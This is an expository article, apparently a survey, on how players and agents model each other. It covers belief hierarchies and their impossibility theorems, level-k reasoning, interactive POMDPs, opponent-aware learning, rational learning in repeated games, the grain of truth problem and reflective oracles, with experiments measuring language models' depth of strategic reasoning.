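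The consequence depends on the language the players think in. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model complete for a language if, whenever a statement in that language is true in some state of one player, the other player has a state in which they assume it. They prove that no model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, which includes "and", "not", "every" and "some". In every model, at least one of six simple statements is true in some state of one player but is not assumed by the other player in any state. The last of the six is "Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong".

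Counting gives a simpler but weaker version of the result. If Bob has two states, there are three non-empty sets of them, so Ann needs at least three states to be able to assume each one. Bob then needs at least seven states to assume each non-empty set of Ann's three, Ann needs 127 to do the same for his seven, and so on. Infinite sets of states don't solve the problem, because Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members. The theorem about first-order logic is stronger because it applies even when the language contains only countably many statements.

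The contradiction arises only if both players must be able to assume everything. If players can describe the game in the same language as the theorist who studies it, there are statements they can think about but cannot assume. Some justifications of backward induction, which solves a game by reasoning from its last move to its first, require a complete model, so they have to restrict what the players can express. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether some logic can express rationality and the other concepts game theorists need and still have complete models for every game.

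### How probabilities escape

Brandenburger and Keisler find several ways to avoid their theorem's conclusion. If players only have to believe statements, not assume them, complete models are easy to build. In one such model, Ann considers exactly one of Bob's states possible in each of her own states, and every state of Bob's is the one she considers possible in some state of hers. For every statement about Bob that can be true, there is then a state in which Ann believes it.

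Another way is to remove negation from the language. The players can then express "Ann considers possible a Bob who considers her possible", but they cannot express D, which is its opposite. Abramsky and Zvesper explain this in terms of fixed points. The argument shows that any operation on statements must have a fixed point if the language can express the operation, meaning that there is some statement whose truth the operation leaves unchanged. Negation changes the truth of every statement, so including it leads to a contradiction. Operations built without negation can have a fixed point.

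The universal type space avoids the paradox by limiting which sets a player can assume. The nearest thing to an assumption in a probabilistic model is the support of a player's belief, which is the smallest closed set with probability 1. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Applied to supports, the argument about Ann and Bob shows only that the set of states in which D is true isn't closed, so Bob cannot assume D. No probability distribution has that set as its support, so the universal space can still have a type for every distribution.

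The economists Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet trace the difference to continuity. In *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (1998), they study players who either know a fact or don't, and prove that no universal space exists for them. Their proof uses a coin toss and two players who are addicted to alcohol. Each player is sober or drunk at each of an endless series of stages:

- A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed.
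- A player who is sober at stage 1 knows whether the other player was sober at stage 0. The same rule links every later finite stage to the one before it.
- Both players eventually give in and stay drunk through all the remaining finite stages.

Suppose Bob's final bout of drinking begins at stage 6. Ann also stays drunk from some stage on, so she can't rule out that Bob held out longer than she did. Even after all the finite stages, she doesn't know whether his final bout began at an even or an odd stage. The model needs a further stage, after all the finite ones, at which a sober player knows which it was. Whether each player is sober at that stage is a new question for the next stage. Heifetz and Samet show that the series can continue through infinite numbers of any size, so every knowledge space leaves out some more complicated description. In *Hierarchies of knowledge* (1999), they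 call the result an unbounded stairway.

With probabilities, the hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs ends. Ann may know that Bob's final bout began at some finite stage without knowing any particular stage by which it had begun. So what she knows about each finite stage doesn't determine whether she knows the general fact. But if she gives the general fact probability 1, the probability that the bout began by stage n must approach 1 as n grows. Her beliefs about the finite stages then determine her belief about all of them together. If probabilities don't have this continuity property, a universal space is no longer guaranteed. *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* (2006) studies probabilities that add up correctly only over finitely many events, and finds that no universal space exists if players must be able to assign a probability to every set of states.

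### Guessing two thirds of the average

People do not work through infinite hierarchies before they act. Experimenters use a guessing game to measure how far people get, and the game became a standard test after Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 study. Each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins.

In the theory of level-k reasoning, a level-0 player guesses at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects the others to be at level 0 and guesses 2/3 × 50 = 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0, which no finite level reaches. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) summarises human experiments in which the most common guesses are those of levels 1 and 2, while advanced game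 theorists converge towards 0.

Reasoning at a low level can work better than reasoning at a high one. Suppose half of a large group guess 33.3 and the other half guess 22.2. The average is 27.8 and the target is 18.5, so the level-2 players miss by 3.7. A player who guesses 0 misses by 18.5, more than anyone else. The best guess depends on how deeply the others reason, which a level-k player assumes without finding out.

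The cognitive hierarchy model makes a less extreme assumption. A player at level k expects a mixture of all the lower levels, in their actual relative proportions. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines this model and the level-k model in one formula, with a parameter that controls how much weight a player gives to the levels further down. Suppose the levels follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice, with an average level of 1. A level-2 player then expects equal numbers of players at levels 0 and 1, so the expected average is 41.7 and the player guesses 27.8. A level-3 player guesses 25.9. Deeper reasoning lowers these guesses much more slowly than in the level-k model, because players at every higher level still expect some level-0 players.

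Neither model lets a player expect to meet an equal, because a level-k player simulates only players at lower levels (*The Architecture of Illusion*, 2026). In a room full of level-2 players, everyone expects a target of 22.2, but the target is 14.8. This error shrinks at higher levels in the guessing game, since the guesses approach 0, but it never shrinks in matching pennies. The table shows what each player does if level-0 players always play heads.

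| Level of both players | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 2 | Tails | Tails | Matcher |
| 3 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | Matcher |
| 5 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |

Each player's choice of heads or tails repeats every four levels, and the winner changes with each level. Morgenstern's Holmes and Moriarty are in this position. Whatever level one of them reaches, the other wins by going one level deeper but loses by going three levels deeper. For example, a level-2 matcher plays tails. That player loses to a level-3 mismatcher, who plays heads, but beats a level-5 mismatcher, who also plays tails.

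### Planning with models of other planners

A level-k player in the guessing game acts once, but many agents act repeatedly, see only part of the world, and can learn about each other. The standard model for a single agent in this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability for each state the world could be in, updates these probabilities after every action and observation, and chooses actions that maximise expected future reward.

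Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP, first published in 2005, extends this model to several agents. The states Ann considers now include models of Bob as well as facts about the world. Some of these models are simple, such as "Bob acts at random". Others describe his beliefs and preferences and assume he acts rationally on them. Since his beliefs may include models of Ann, the nesting can again go on forever.

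Their main example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent gains 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening, which tells it the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side for the next round. Ann's reward doesn't depend on what Bob does in the same round, but she still has to predict him, because once he opens a door, her earlier observations no longer tell her where the tiger is. She can sometimes hear a door creak, which gives her a clue to what he did.

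Suppose neither Ann nor Bob has any idea where the tiger is, and Ann knows this about Bob. She listens and hears a growl from the left. Her update works as follows:

1. She calculates what Bob would do. Opening a door would earn him −45 on average, so she concludes that he listened too.
2. She predicts how their actions changed the world. Nobody opened a door, so the tiger stayed where it was.
3. She applies her own observation, which raises her probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85.
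4. She updates her model of Bob for each growl he could have heard. He heard one from the left with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745.

Ann now assigns probability 0.745 to Bob being 85% confident that the tiger is on the left, and 0.255 to him being 85% confident that it is on the right. Agents in this framework can't read each other's code or observe each other's beliefs, so all their evidence comes from the shared world. If Ann and Bob keep listening, the number of sequences that Bob could have heard doubles every round.

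With unlimited nesting, a program can only approach the correct update and the best plan. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore cut off the hierarchy. A level-0 agent treats other agents' actions as random noise in the world. A level-1 agent models level-0 agents, a level-2 agent models agents up to level 1, and so on. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, this is about 1,000 at level 3 and a million at level 6. Solving even one POMDP over a long but limited period takes a lot of computation, and no program can solve every POMDP that runs forever.

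*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces computation by sampling, but the resulting plan is approximate. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) instead simplifies the predicted agent by modeling it as a planner that sees the whole state of the world. The time needed to compute this prediction grows only linearly with the depth of reasoning. The guarantee on Ann's plan depends on how accurate this simplified model of Bob is, so the method is best suited to agents with good sensors.

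Methods that need less computation allow more levels, but an agent at any level may still fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent, as Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge. To avoid this weakness, an agent would have to model how the other agent models it, which leads back to the halting problem. Reflective oracles remove the limit on depth by giving all the agents access to the same imagined device.

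### Learners that anticipate learning

The same fault appears in algorithms that learn by trial and error. An ordinary one adjusts its policy to what the other player is doing now. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and others introduced LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which takes into account how its own policy will affect the opponent's next adjustment.

Suppose the mismatcher in matching pennies currently plays heads with probability 0.6. An ordinary learner playing the matcher would move towards always playing heads, which earns 0.6 per round. Now suppose the mismatcher also learns, changing its probability of heads by 0.1 × (1 − 2p) when the matcher plays heads with probability p. If the matcher always plays heads, the mismatcher's probability falls to 0.5 and the matcher earns only 0.5. If the matcher plays heads with probability 0.75, the mismatcher's probability falls only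 to 0.55 and the matcher earns 0.525, the most it can earn after one adjustment. A learner that anticipates the adjustment will therefore move towards 0.75.

This calculation is correct if the mismatcher is an ordinary learner. If the mismatcher anticipates the matcher's learning in the same way, it will adjust differently from what the matcher prepared for. In effect, the matcher is at level 1 and assumes its opponent is at level 0. Meulemans and colleagues find that such algorithms, which include LOLA and successors published from 2022 to 2024, often make this assumption without stating it. Meulemans worked on one of these successors. A designer could add a second layer of anticipation, but the learner would then be wrong about opponents with two layers. Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that predict their own actions together with everyone else's, so that no agent has to treat the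 others as simpler than itself.

### How deeply language models reason about others

Researchers have started to use guessing games to measure the depth of reasoning in language models, but a low guess is not always evidence of deep reasoning. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) compares models with 132 students and 130 professionals who had played a two-player version. With two players, the smaller number always wins. If the guesses are 10 and 60, for example, the target is 23.3, which is closer to 10. A player who notices this should guess 0 and doesn't need to predict the opponent.

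The game also appears in many textbooks, so a model may answer 22.2 or 0 because its training data describes people giving those answers. The experimenters therefore reworded the rules to disguise the game, and had each model play 25 independent rounds without instructions on how to reason.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses games in which the right answer changes with the opponent's depth of reasoning, so a player who has memorized one good answer will fail against most opponents. One is the 11–20 game. In its usual version, each of two players asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other. If a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9.

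In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B each play four games against opponents from level 0 to level 9, so correct answers require reasoning at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the model reads a description of how deeply its opponent reasons. In the other, it sees only a sample of the opponent's past actions and has to infer the level. This second condition is closer to the problem that Ann and Bob face, although these opponents have a fixed level and do not adapt to the model. To check whether each model's written reasoning supports its answer, another language model extracts the values stated in the reasoning without seeing the final action.

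*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tests whether models adjust their depth when they repeatedly play the guessing game and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. In the guessing game, models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) roughly followed the level-k sequence, with larger models guessing lower. The correlation between size and guess was −0.8 at a low randomness setting and −0.4 at a high one. The 32-billion-parameter model did not follow this pattern and settled on a constant guess.

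None of the models changed its level in response to the other players. In the public goods game, contributions fell over the rounds only among 3-billion-parameter models whose instructions presented the game as a competition, and then by at most 0.63 tokens a round. The study concludes that a model retrieves the level that its training associates with a type of game instead of calculating one for the players it faces. An opponent who discovered this fixed level could keep winning by reasoning exactly one level deeper. These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

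## Can agents learn to predict each other by playing repeatedly?

A level-k player makes an assumption about how deeply the opponent reasons and never checks it. A player who meets the same opponent in every round could start with a broad prior and update it from the opponent's actions. This works against an opponent whose habits don't change while the player learns them. When both players learn, each one's strategy depends on what the other has done, and a player whose prior omits such strategies may never learn to predict the opponent.

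### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that players can learn to predict each other. Their players repeat a game forever, see all past actions and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a strategy that maximises expected discounted reward under that prior. If every prior contains a grain of truth, the players' forecasts become accurate. For any ε above 0, play also eventually resembles play in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

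The players don't need the same prior, and the grain of truth can be very small. Their initial forecasts may also be poor.

Kalai and Lehrer's example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let g_t be the strategy that cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, and that also answers any earlier defection by defecting forever. The strategy g_0 always defects, and g_∞ is grim trigger. Suppose each player gives g_∞ a prior probability of 0.1 and each finite g_t a probability of 0.9 × 2^(−(t+1)). After n rounds of mutual cooperation, only g_∞ and the finite strategies from g_n onwards are still possible. Those finite strategies have a combined prior of 0.9 × 2^(−n), so the probability of g_∞ is now

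0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−n)).

| Rounds of mutual cooperation | Probability of g_∞ | Forecast that the other cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

This class contains a best response to every prior over it, as Wyeth and colleagues note. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect forever too. Until then, a player only has to decide how long to keep cooperating. The plan to stop after t rounds is g_t, and the plan never to stop is g_∞.

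The best g_t depends on the prior and on how much the player values later rounds. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each round counts γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before. Under the prior above, g_∞ earns about 12.8 in total and immediate defection earns 12.2. The advantage of g_∞ grows as the other player keeps cooperating, so g_∞ is the best response. With the same prior and γ = 0.6, g_∞ earns 3.6 and immediate defection earns 4.7, which is the most any strategy can earn.

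Two patient players therefore cooperate forever, and each becomes almost certain that the other will continue. Two impatient players defect from the start. If a patient player meets an impatient one, the patient player gets 0 in round 1 and both defect afterwards. The patient player had given g_0 a probability of 0.45, so it needs only one defection to identify g_0.

### The merging of opinions

The forecasts in this example improve because the probability of g_∞ starts at 0.1. The product of a player's forecasts of cooperation for the first n rounds is the probability they originally gave to n cooperative rounds. This product can never fall below 0.1, because g_∞ alone contributes that much. If the forecasts stayed at 0.89, their product would be below 0.1 after 20 rounds, so the forecasts have to rise towards 1. The same argument limits the errors of Solomonoff's forecaster.

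A similar argument applies to an opponent who randomises. If the player's prior gives the opponent's actual strategy a weight of w, the probability of the history so far under that strategy is at most 1/w times its probability under the prior. Wrong forecasts increase the ratio of these two probabilities on average, so the player can't keep making large errors. For an opponent with two actions, the expected sum over all rounds of the squared errors in the forecast probability of an action is at most ln(1/w)/2. With w = 0.1, the forecast is therefore wrong by more than 0.1 in at most about 115 rounds on average. With w = 0.000001, the limit is about 690 rounds.

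David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a more general theorem in 1962, on what statisticians call the merging of opinions. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probabilities of a process and another starts with a prior. If the prior gives a positive probability to every set of infinite histories whose true probability is positive, the two forecasters' predictions of the entire future almost certainly converge. This condition, called absolute continuity, ensures that the ratio of the probabilities they give to what has been observed settles at a finite value. Further observations then hardly change the ratio, so the forecasters must almost agree about what they will observe.

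*Belief Learning*, a reference article on such models, gives absolute continuity as the exact condition in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. A grain of truth guarantees absolute continuity but is not necessary for it. For example, suppose Ann and Bob are each certain that the other uses grim trigger, but both actually cooperate whatever happens. Each player's prior puts zero probability on the other's actual strategy, so there is no grain of truth. But both correctly expect permanent cooperation, so absolute continuity holds.

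A player can also learn to forecast the next round without absolute continuity. Suppose the opponent plays heads with probability 0.3 in every round, and the player starts with a uniform prior over all such probabilities from 0 to 1. The player's forecast for the next round approaches 0.3. But the player always gives zero probability to the long-run frequency of heads being exactly 0.3, which is certain to occur. The player's forecasts therefore merge with the truth over any fixed number of rounds, but not over the entire future.

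### What kind of equilibrium the players reach

Players who all forecast accurately and respond optimally may still not be in equilibrium. One reason, given in *Belief Learning*, is that players learn only about situations that arise. Ann and Bob, who both cooperate unconditionally, are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting. Neither ever defects, because each expects the other to punish it permanently. Their actions are the same as those of two players who really use grim trigger, and that pair is in equilibrium when γ is at least 1/2. Kalai and Lehrer proved that, in general, the players' strategies can be replaced with equilibrium strategies that produce the same actions, so the theorem guarantees only that the players act as they would in some equilibrium.

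The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the prisoner's dilemma, they may end up cooperating forever or defecting forever, depending on their priors and discount factors. If players are patient, a repeated game usually has many other equilibria. Learning lets them forecast play in the equilibrium they are in, but it doesn't help them reach a better one.

### The grain of truth problem

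The theorem assumes a grain of truth but does not explain how the players would get one. To form a suitable prior, a player has to list the strategies the other might use. If the other player is also a Bayesian who plays a best response, the list has to include the best responses of players who are unsure which strategy on that same list they face. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that meets this condition.

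The class of g_t strategies meets this condition, but it is small. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the class no longer meets the condition once tit-for-tat is added. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a player gives g_0 a probability of 0.96, tit-for-tat 0.03, and all the other g_t strategies 0.01 combined. Under these beliefs, the other player will almost certainly defect in round 1. The player's expected total is about 10.6 from opening with a defection and then continuing optimally, and at most 9.8 from opening with cooperation.

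If the other player cooperates in round 1, the player assigns a probability of 0.75 to the other player using tit-for-tat. Permanent defection would earn 10 from round 2 onwards. The player can instead cooperate in rounds 2 and 3, then keep cooperating only if the other player cooperates in round 3. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 3 because the player cooperated in round 2, so this plan earns 22.3 on average. The best response therefore defects first and may later cooperate. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because the g_t strategies never cooperate after a defection and tit-for-tat never defects first.

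Adding the missing best response to the class may leave the larger class missing a different best response. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996, final version 1997) starts with a class of three strategies for matching pennies: always play heads, always play tails, and toss a fair coin every round. Extending this example shows how the additions continue.

1. A matcher who gives weight to all three strategies watches the mismatcher's coin in round 1 and copies it from round 2 onwards. This is a best response, because the matcher wins half the rounds against a coin-tosser in any case. It is not in the class, because none of the three strategies reacts to anything.
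2. Suppose the class now includes this strategy. A mismatcher who considers it likely plays heads in round 1 and switches to tails in round 2. This wins every round after the first, and it is also new.
3. If the class includes the switch too, a matcher who sees heads in round 1 can't tell whether the opponent always plays heads or is about to change. The matcher therefore waits and copies the coin from round 2.
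4. A mismatcher who expects this waits until round 3 to switch, and so on.

Each added strategy makes the next best response depend on a later round. *Belief Learning* describes the same pattern for strategies that remember only the last k rounds. A player who expects such an opponent needs to remember more than k rounds to respond optimally. A class containing every possible strategy would need no further additions, but no prior would let a player learn to predict every strategy in it.

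The three-strategy class can fail even when the players have the same interests. Suppose both get 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. In round 1, Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails. Each then copies the other's first coin, so Ann switches to tails and Bob to heads. Each has now seen the other play one head and one tail, and concludes that the other is tossing a fair coin. Heads and tails then seem equally good to both players, so Ann has no reason to stop playing tails and Bob has no reason to stop playing heads. They can mismatch forever while each predicts that the other will play heads with probability 1/2.

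### Nachbar's impossibility results

Nachbar proved that this conflict arises for every class that meets some seemingly reasonable conditions. He wanted players to learn an equilibrium starting from open-minded beliefs, rather than from beliefs already fitted to one another.

Suppose a player treats the opponent as a coin of unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior over that bias. The player then forecasts heads with probability (number of heads so far + 1)/(number of rounds so far + 2). Game theorists call this kind of learning fictitious play. The table applies Nachbar's conditions to two such players in matching pennies.

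| Condition | What it requires | Two players who treat each other as biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | If both players use strategies from the class, each learns to forecast the other | Met, because the frequency of heads reveals the bias |
| Caution | A player who considers a strategy possible also considers simple variations of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped | Met, because every bias is possible |
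| Symmetry | The same criteria determine which strategies each player considers possible | Met, because both consider all biases |
| Purity | For every strategy that randomises, the class includes one that always makes a definite choice among the actions the first might take | Met, because the class includes "always heads" and "always tails" |
| Consistency | Each player has a best response that the other considers possible | Not met |

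Consistency fails because neither player acts like a biased coin. Suppose both play heads when undecided. The matcher's first seven coins are HHHTTTT and the mismatcher's are HTTTTTH, and both continue to play in long runs. Over time, each player's forecast approaches 1/2 and each side comes up about half the time. But in almost every round, each player is certain to play one particular side. An onlooker could see the runs, but the players continue to believe they face independent tosses. Nachbar, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003; final version 2005), compares this to players who each feel certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

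In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, the 1997 theorem says that no beliefs and no class can meet all of these conditions, however patient the players are. For a broader range of games without dominant strategies, it requires the players to be sufficiently impatient. The argument for matching pennies is short:

1. Suppose the matcher's class contains a deterministic strategy s. Let s′ be the mismatcher's strategy that works out what s will play next and plays the opposite.
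2. Since s′ is only a simple variation of s, caution and symmetry put it in the mismatcher's class.
3. By learnability, a matcher who plays s against s′ comes to predict s′, and therefore sees that s will lose every future round.
4. The matcher could do better by switching, so s is not a best response to the matcher's beliefs.
5. If a strategy that randomises were a best response, every deterministic strategy that uses only the actions it might take would be one too. Purity puts such a strategy in the class, and step 4 rules it out.

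The matcher therefore has no best response in the class, which contradicts consistency. The argument holds however complicated the strategies are. A class of all short programs fails because its best responses are longer programs, and adding more programs to the class makes its best responses longer still.

The same proof doesn't work for players who randomise and settle for nearly optimal play. Against s′, a fair coin wins half the rounds, so step 3 no longer applies. Nachbar's later paper covers most of these cases using what he calls evil twins. An evil twin of a strategy is an opposing strategy that would eventually lead a player who forecasts accurately to stop using the original. For example, always playing heads is an evil twin of tossing a fair coin, because a matcher who has learned to expect heads should stop tossing. Learnability and consistency can't both hold if, for every strategy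 Bob thinks Ann might use, Ann thinks Bob might use its evil twin, and vice versa. The theorem covers ε-best responses for small enough ε, and it combines caution, symmetry and purity in a single weaker condition that the published version calls CSP.

An ε-best response has to remain nearly optimal in every situation the player considers possible, not only on average at the start. Otherwise a strategy could qualify just because the situations where it does badly seemed unlikely beforehand. Suppose both players must choose from the three strategies in Nachbar's example. Always playing heads may seem almost optimal to a matcher who thinks the opponent is slightly more likely to play heads. But if the opponent plays only tails, the matcher will soon know this and still have to keep playing heads, losing every round.

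Nachbar relates his results to the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1985 observation that if a Bayesian considers a sufficiently varied set of processes possible, their own forecasts form a process more complicated than any in the set. AIXI has the same difficulty, since it is more powerful than every environment it considers. Nachbar concludes that a strong form of the principle "whatever is optimal for me I should believe possible for my opponent" leads to paradox when used as an axiom of rationality.

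### Payoffs that are never exactly equal

Nachbar's theorems assume restrictions on what players believe. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) allows any beliefs and any rule for learning from observed play, but makes the payoffs slightly uncertain. In its example, the winner of each round of matching pennies gets a treat instead of a dollar. The matcher gets an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. Neither player knows exactly how much the other values each treat.

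Suppose the matcher's payoffs are almost the usual ones:

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 1.003 | 0.001 |
| Matcher plays tails | −0.002 | 0.998 |

If the matcher forecasts heads with probability q, the two coins are equally good only when

1.003q + 0.001(1 − q) = −0.002q + 0.998(1 − q),

so q must be exactly 997/2002, or about 0.498002. If the forecast is 0.498, tails earns 0.000004 more than heads, and a perfectly rational matcher is certain to play it.

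As in the ordinary game, both players can forecast accurately only if they randomise, and a rational player randomises only when its options have exactly equal expected payoffs.

Such a tie almost never occurs. The payoffs are drawn once, at random from a continuous range, before the first round, and each player sees only their own. The mismatcher's strategy can't depend on payoffs that only the matcher knows, so the matcher's forecasts can't depend on them either. After any number of rounds, there are finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many possible forecasts. The probability that the matcher's payoffs produce an exact tie under any of these forecasts is zero.

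This simple version applies to players who care only about the current round, a case that James Jordan had analysed in 1993. Foster and Young extend the result to patient players, who might also choose heads or tails for other reasons, such as the effect on the opponent's later play. If both players learned to predict, there would be long stretches in which almost all forecasts were nearly right. Neither player could then expect much more than an even split, because one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss. If one player were nearly certain to play heads, or nearly certain to play tails, during such a stretch, the other would expect to gain from it, so both must randomise in every round. The matcher would then have to be indifferent between playing heads throughout the stretch and playing tails throughout. A small rise in the matcher's payoffs for heads breaks this tie too, if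 the stretch is long enough.

Foster and Young conclude that when the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. A player counts as having learned if the average squared error of its forecasts approaches zero, even if it occasionally forecasts badly. The theorem also covers other two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium has both players use every action with positive probability.

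Their result doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because these players cannot all satisfy its condition. The result also depends on the continuous range of payoffs. *Belief Learning* explains that if the ordinary payoffs of matching pennies have positive probability, players who learn to forecast each other's play on average over the possible payoffs also learn to forecast their actual opponent. They end up choosing heads or tails with equal probability. With a continuous range, players learn more and more about each other's payoffs, but never enough to forecast their actual opponent. A player who knows their own payoffs chooses heads or tails without randomizing, but the choice looks random to an opponent who doesn't know those payoffs.

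### Which conditions are too strong?

Perfect rationality is the least realistic condition in Foster and Young's theorem. A matcher who tosses a fair coin when the forecast is 0.498 gives up only 0.000002 on average. If players ignore differences this small, they can randomise, and the proof no longer applies. Nachbar's later theorem covers players who accept small losses, so this objection does not affect it.

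Learnability is more open to dispute. Nachbar requires each player to learn to predict every strategy in the opponent's class, whichever strategy the player uses from their own class. Norman (2022) objects that convergence to Nash equilibrium requires only that players learn to predict optimal play. They don't need to predict an evil twin that no rational opponent would use. Norman shows that consistent beliefs exist under this weaker condition in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players do best by choosing matching actions. But these players may be unable to predict an opponent who makes mistakes, and their beliefs have to reflect what is optimal for the other player.

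Nachbar anticipated part of this drawback. If learnability and consistency both hold, the players' beliefs must exclude some strategies that an open-minded person would consider possible. To that extent, the players have already moved towards an equilibrium before the first round. The g_t class excludes tit-for-tat and every other forgiving strategy.

Consistency is not necessary for convergence either. *Belief Learning* notes that some versions of fictitious play converge to approximate equilibrium even though each player is wrong about what kind of strategy the other uses. In these versions, players choose nearly optimal actions instead of exact best responses. Nachbar's theorems limit what players can believe if their learning is to rest on beliefs that are both open-minded and compatible with the other player's rationality, but they don't prove that learning must fail. *Belief Learning*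 leaves open whether weaker conditions could be both achievable and interesting.

*The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that when players don't know each other's payoffs, the right solution concept is an equilibrium of their beliefs, not of the strategies they actually use. By this standard, two players who use fictitious play in matching pennies succeed, because each one's forecast that the other will play heads approaches 1/2. But each player still shows the same side in long runs, and an opponent who noticed the runs could win far more than half the rounds.

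Each of these proposals gives up some accuracy, some open-mindedness or the requirement of exact best responses. Wyeth and colleagues instead construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and its own best responses, by giving all the players access to a reflective oracle.

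## How can a machine predict machines as powerful as itself?

A reflective oracle gives every program in a game forecasts that stay correct after the programs act on them. Economists studied the same problem for public forecasts about people long before anyone studied it for programs.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether anyone could publish a correct forecast if people change their behaviour after reading it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls that year. Suppose 60% of voters support a candidate. If a pollster publishes this figure, some of her supporters feel safe enough to stay at home, and she gets 54%. If the pollster publishes 54% instead, a few of them come back and she gets 55.2%. These results fit a rule by which a published forecast f leads to a vote share of 0.66 − 0.2f.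 The pollster should therefore publish 55%, because

0.66 − 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.55.

A correct forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the result. The vote share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the result is at least as high as a forecast of 0 and at most as high as a forecast of 1. Some forecast from 0 to 1 must therefore equal its result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any number of quantities. If a continuous rule moves every point of a solid ball or cube to a point in the same shape, at least one point stays where it is. For example, if someone lays a map of a city on a table in that city, one point on the map lies directly above the place it represents.

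Yes-or-no forecasts have no such guarantee. Suppose that if the pollster says the candidate will win, her supporters stay at home and she loses, but if the pollster says she will lose, they turn out and she wins. Both forecasts are false, and the pollster has no intermediate forecast to publish. Even a forecast of the vote share can fail if voters' response changes abruptly as the forecast changes. If she gets 45% after any forecast above 50% and 55% after any other, no forecast is correct.

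Rational players react abruptly too. In matching pennies, the matcher switches from tails to heads as soon as the mismatcher's probability of heads rises above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the matcher is indifferent, so the best responses include playing heads with any probability from 0 to 1. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani proved a fixed-point theorem for reactions of this kind. It allows a range of responses at a single point, as long as the range includes everything between any two of its members and the responses never jump between values without covering those in between. John Nash used the theorem in 1950 to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

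Nash's theorem shows that consistent forecasts exist, but not how the players could obtain them. Unlike the pollster, who is not one of the voters, a player who computes the equilibrium is part of the game.

### What a reflective oracle answers

A halting oracle doesn't help players predict others that have the same oracle, because the diagonal argument also applies to programs that use the oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the same obstacle for every deterministic oracle. If all programs share a deterministic oracle, none of them can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the whole class, and a stronger oracle only creates a new class of stronger programs to predict.

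In 2015 Fallenstein and colleagues avoided this regress with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query names a program T, an input x and a threshold p, which is a fraction from 0 to 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T may toss coins and may use the same oracle. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
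- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers no.

If T is certain to output either 0 or 1, the second condition applies exactly when its probability of outputting 1 is below p. When that probability equals p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer yes, no, or randomise between them in any proportion. If such a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer yes at a threshold of 0.2 and no at 0.4, but may give either answer at 0.3. The oracle randomises independently for each query, even if a program repeats the same one.

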